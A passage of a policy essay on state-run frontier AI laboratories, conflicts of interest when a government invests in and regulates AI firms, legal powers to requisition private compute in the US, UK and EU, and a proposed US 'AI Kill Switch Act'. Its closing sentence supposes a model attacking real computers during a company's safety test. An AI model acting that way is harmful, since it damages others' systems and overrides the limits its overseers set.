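A government laboratory could make AI more dangerous by giving companies and other countries another rival. If it published its discoveries, companies could also use them to move faster. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* replies that a public project can avoid the commercial pressure to "release or perish" and spend longer on basic research. But the think tank also supports handing successful projects to private investors later, which would bring back the commercial pressure.

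Belfield replies that a partnership with a clear lead would have time to test its models properly and could show rivals parts of its risk assessments to reassure them. That argument works best once the partnership has absorbed the private projects. Until then, the partnership would be an extra competitor, and China might respond to the prospect of a permanent American lead by speeding up.

Belfield estimates that absorbing the private projects could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and warns that a government could misuse such a powerful system against its own citizens. Involving allies and companies would make secret misuse harder, since many people would have to know about it. Belfield also wants Congress and the courts to supervise the project. But if the US government owned the only frontier models and could outvote or ignore its partners, the main protection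 against misuse would be the partners' ability to leave, and leaving would end their access to the models.

The European proposal has stronger protection because its member countries would share control. The Centre for Future Generations also wants the laboratory to decide in advance which AI abilities should trigger extra checks, before anyone is under pressure to release a particular model. But under shared control, members may disagree or favour research that helps their own industries, and the laboratory could move too slowly to stay near the frontier.

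### One government as builder, customer, investor and overseer

The US government is already building machines for the Genesis Mission, buying AI for its spy agencies, and testing companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It may also become an investor in AI companies. The news aggregator AInauten's *OpenAI 'in early talks to give 5% stake to US government'* describes reports of early discussions with OpenAI about a plan under which other American AI companies would also offer shares.

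A government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator can conflict. If officials found that an OpenAI model was unsafe, blocking it could reduce the value of the government's shares and interrupt work at agencies that used it. If they allowed it but blocked a competitor's model, the competitor would have good reason to suspect favouritism. The UK has a milder version of this problem, since its Sovereign AI Unit invests in companies while AISI tests models, and the two bodies share a reserved track on AIRR.

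The usual solution is to give the roles to separate agencies, as the United States did with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that promotion weakened its regulation. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

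Splitting up the US Atomic Energy Commission gave commercial reactors a regulator that didn't also have to promote them. But the Department of Energy still regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites. An AI regulator with power only over companies would likewise leave a government laboratory to oversee itself, so a law creating such a laboratory should require independent tests of its models too. The regulator would also need its own budget and staff, and a head whom the minister responsible for the laboratory couldn't dismiss. International inspectors could provide a further check, which would be especially useful if every national agency answered to the same president or prime minister.

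### Whether a government can take over private compute

In an emergency, a government might want to use a company's chips rather than spend years building its own machine. Section 101 of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that are necessary for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but US law probably doesn't let the government seize a data centre outright. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

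A priority order could cover, for example, 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the government would pay about $540 million and get 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about three times the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The company receiving the order would probably challenge it in court, and the government would still need its own code, data and engineers to make good use of the chips.

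The original act also let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take control of wire communications facilities, with compensation, during a war or threat of war. It is unclear whether a data centre that trains AI would count as one.

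The UK government has a more direct power under section 22 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. They can do so only in a serious emergency that existing law can't deal with adequately. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them, although ministers can make new ones. Thirty days is long enough to run an existing model during a crisis, but the power is a poor basis for a three-month training run. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the Commission to place priority orders with some chip factories during a shortage, but gives it no power over private computing time.

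The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would let the government stop private models without taking over the chips. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to suspend, slow or shut down models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. But the bill generally covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not cover a model that attacked real computers during a company's own safety test.
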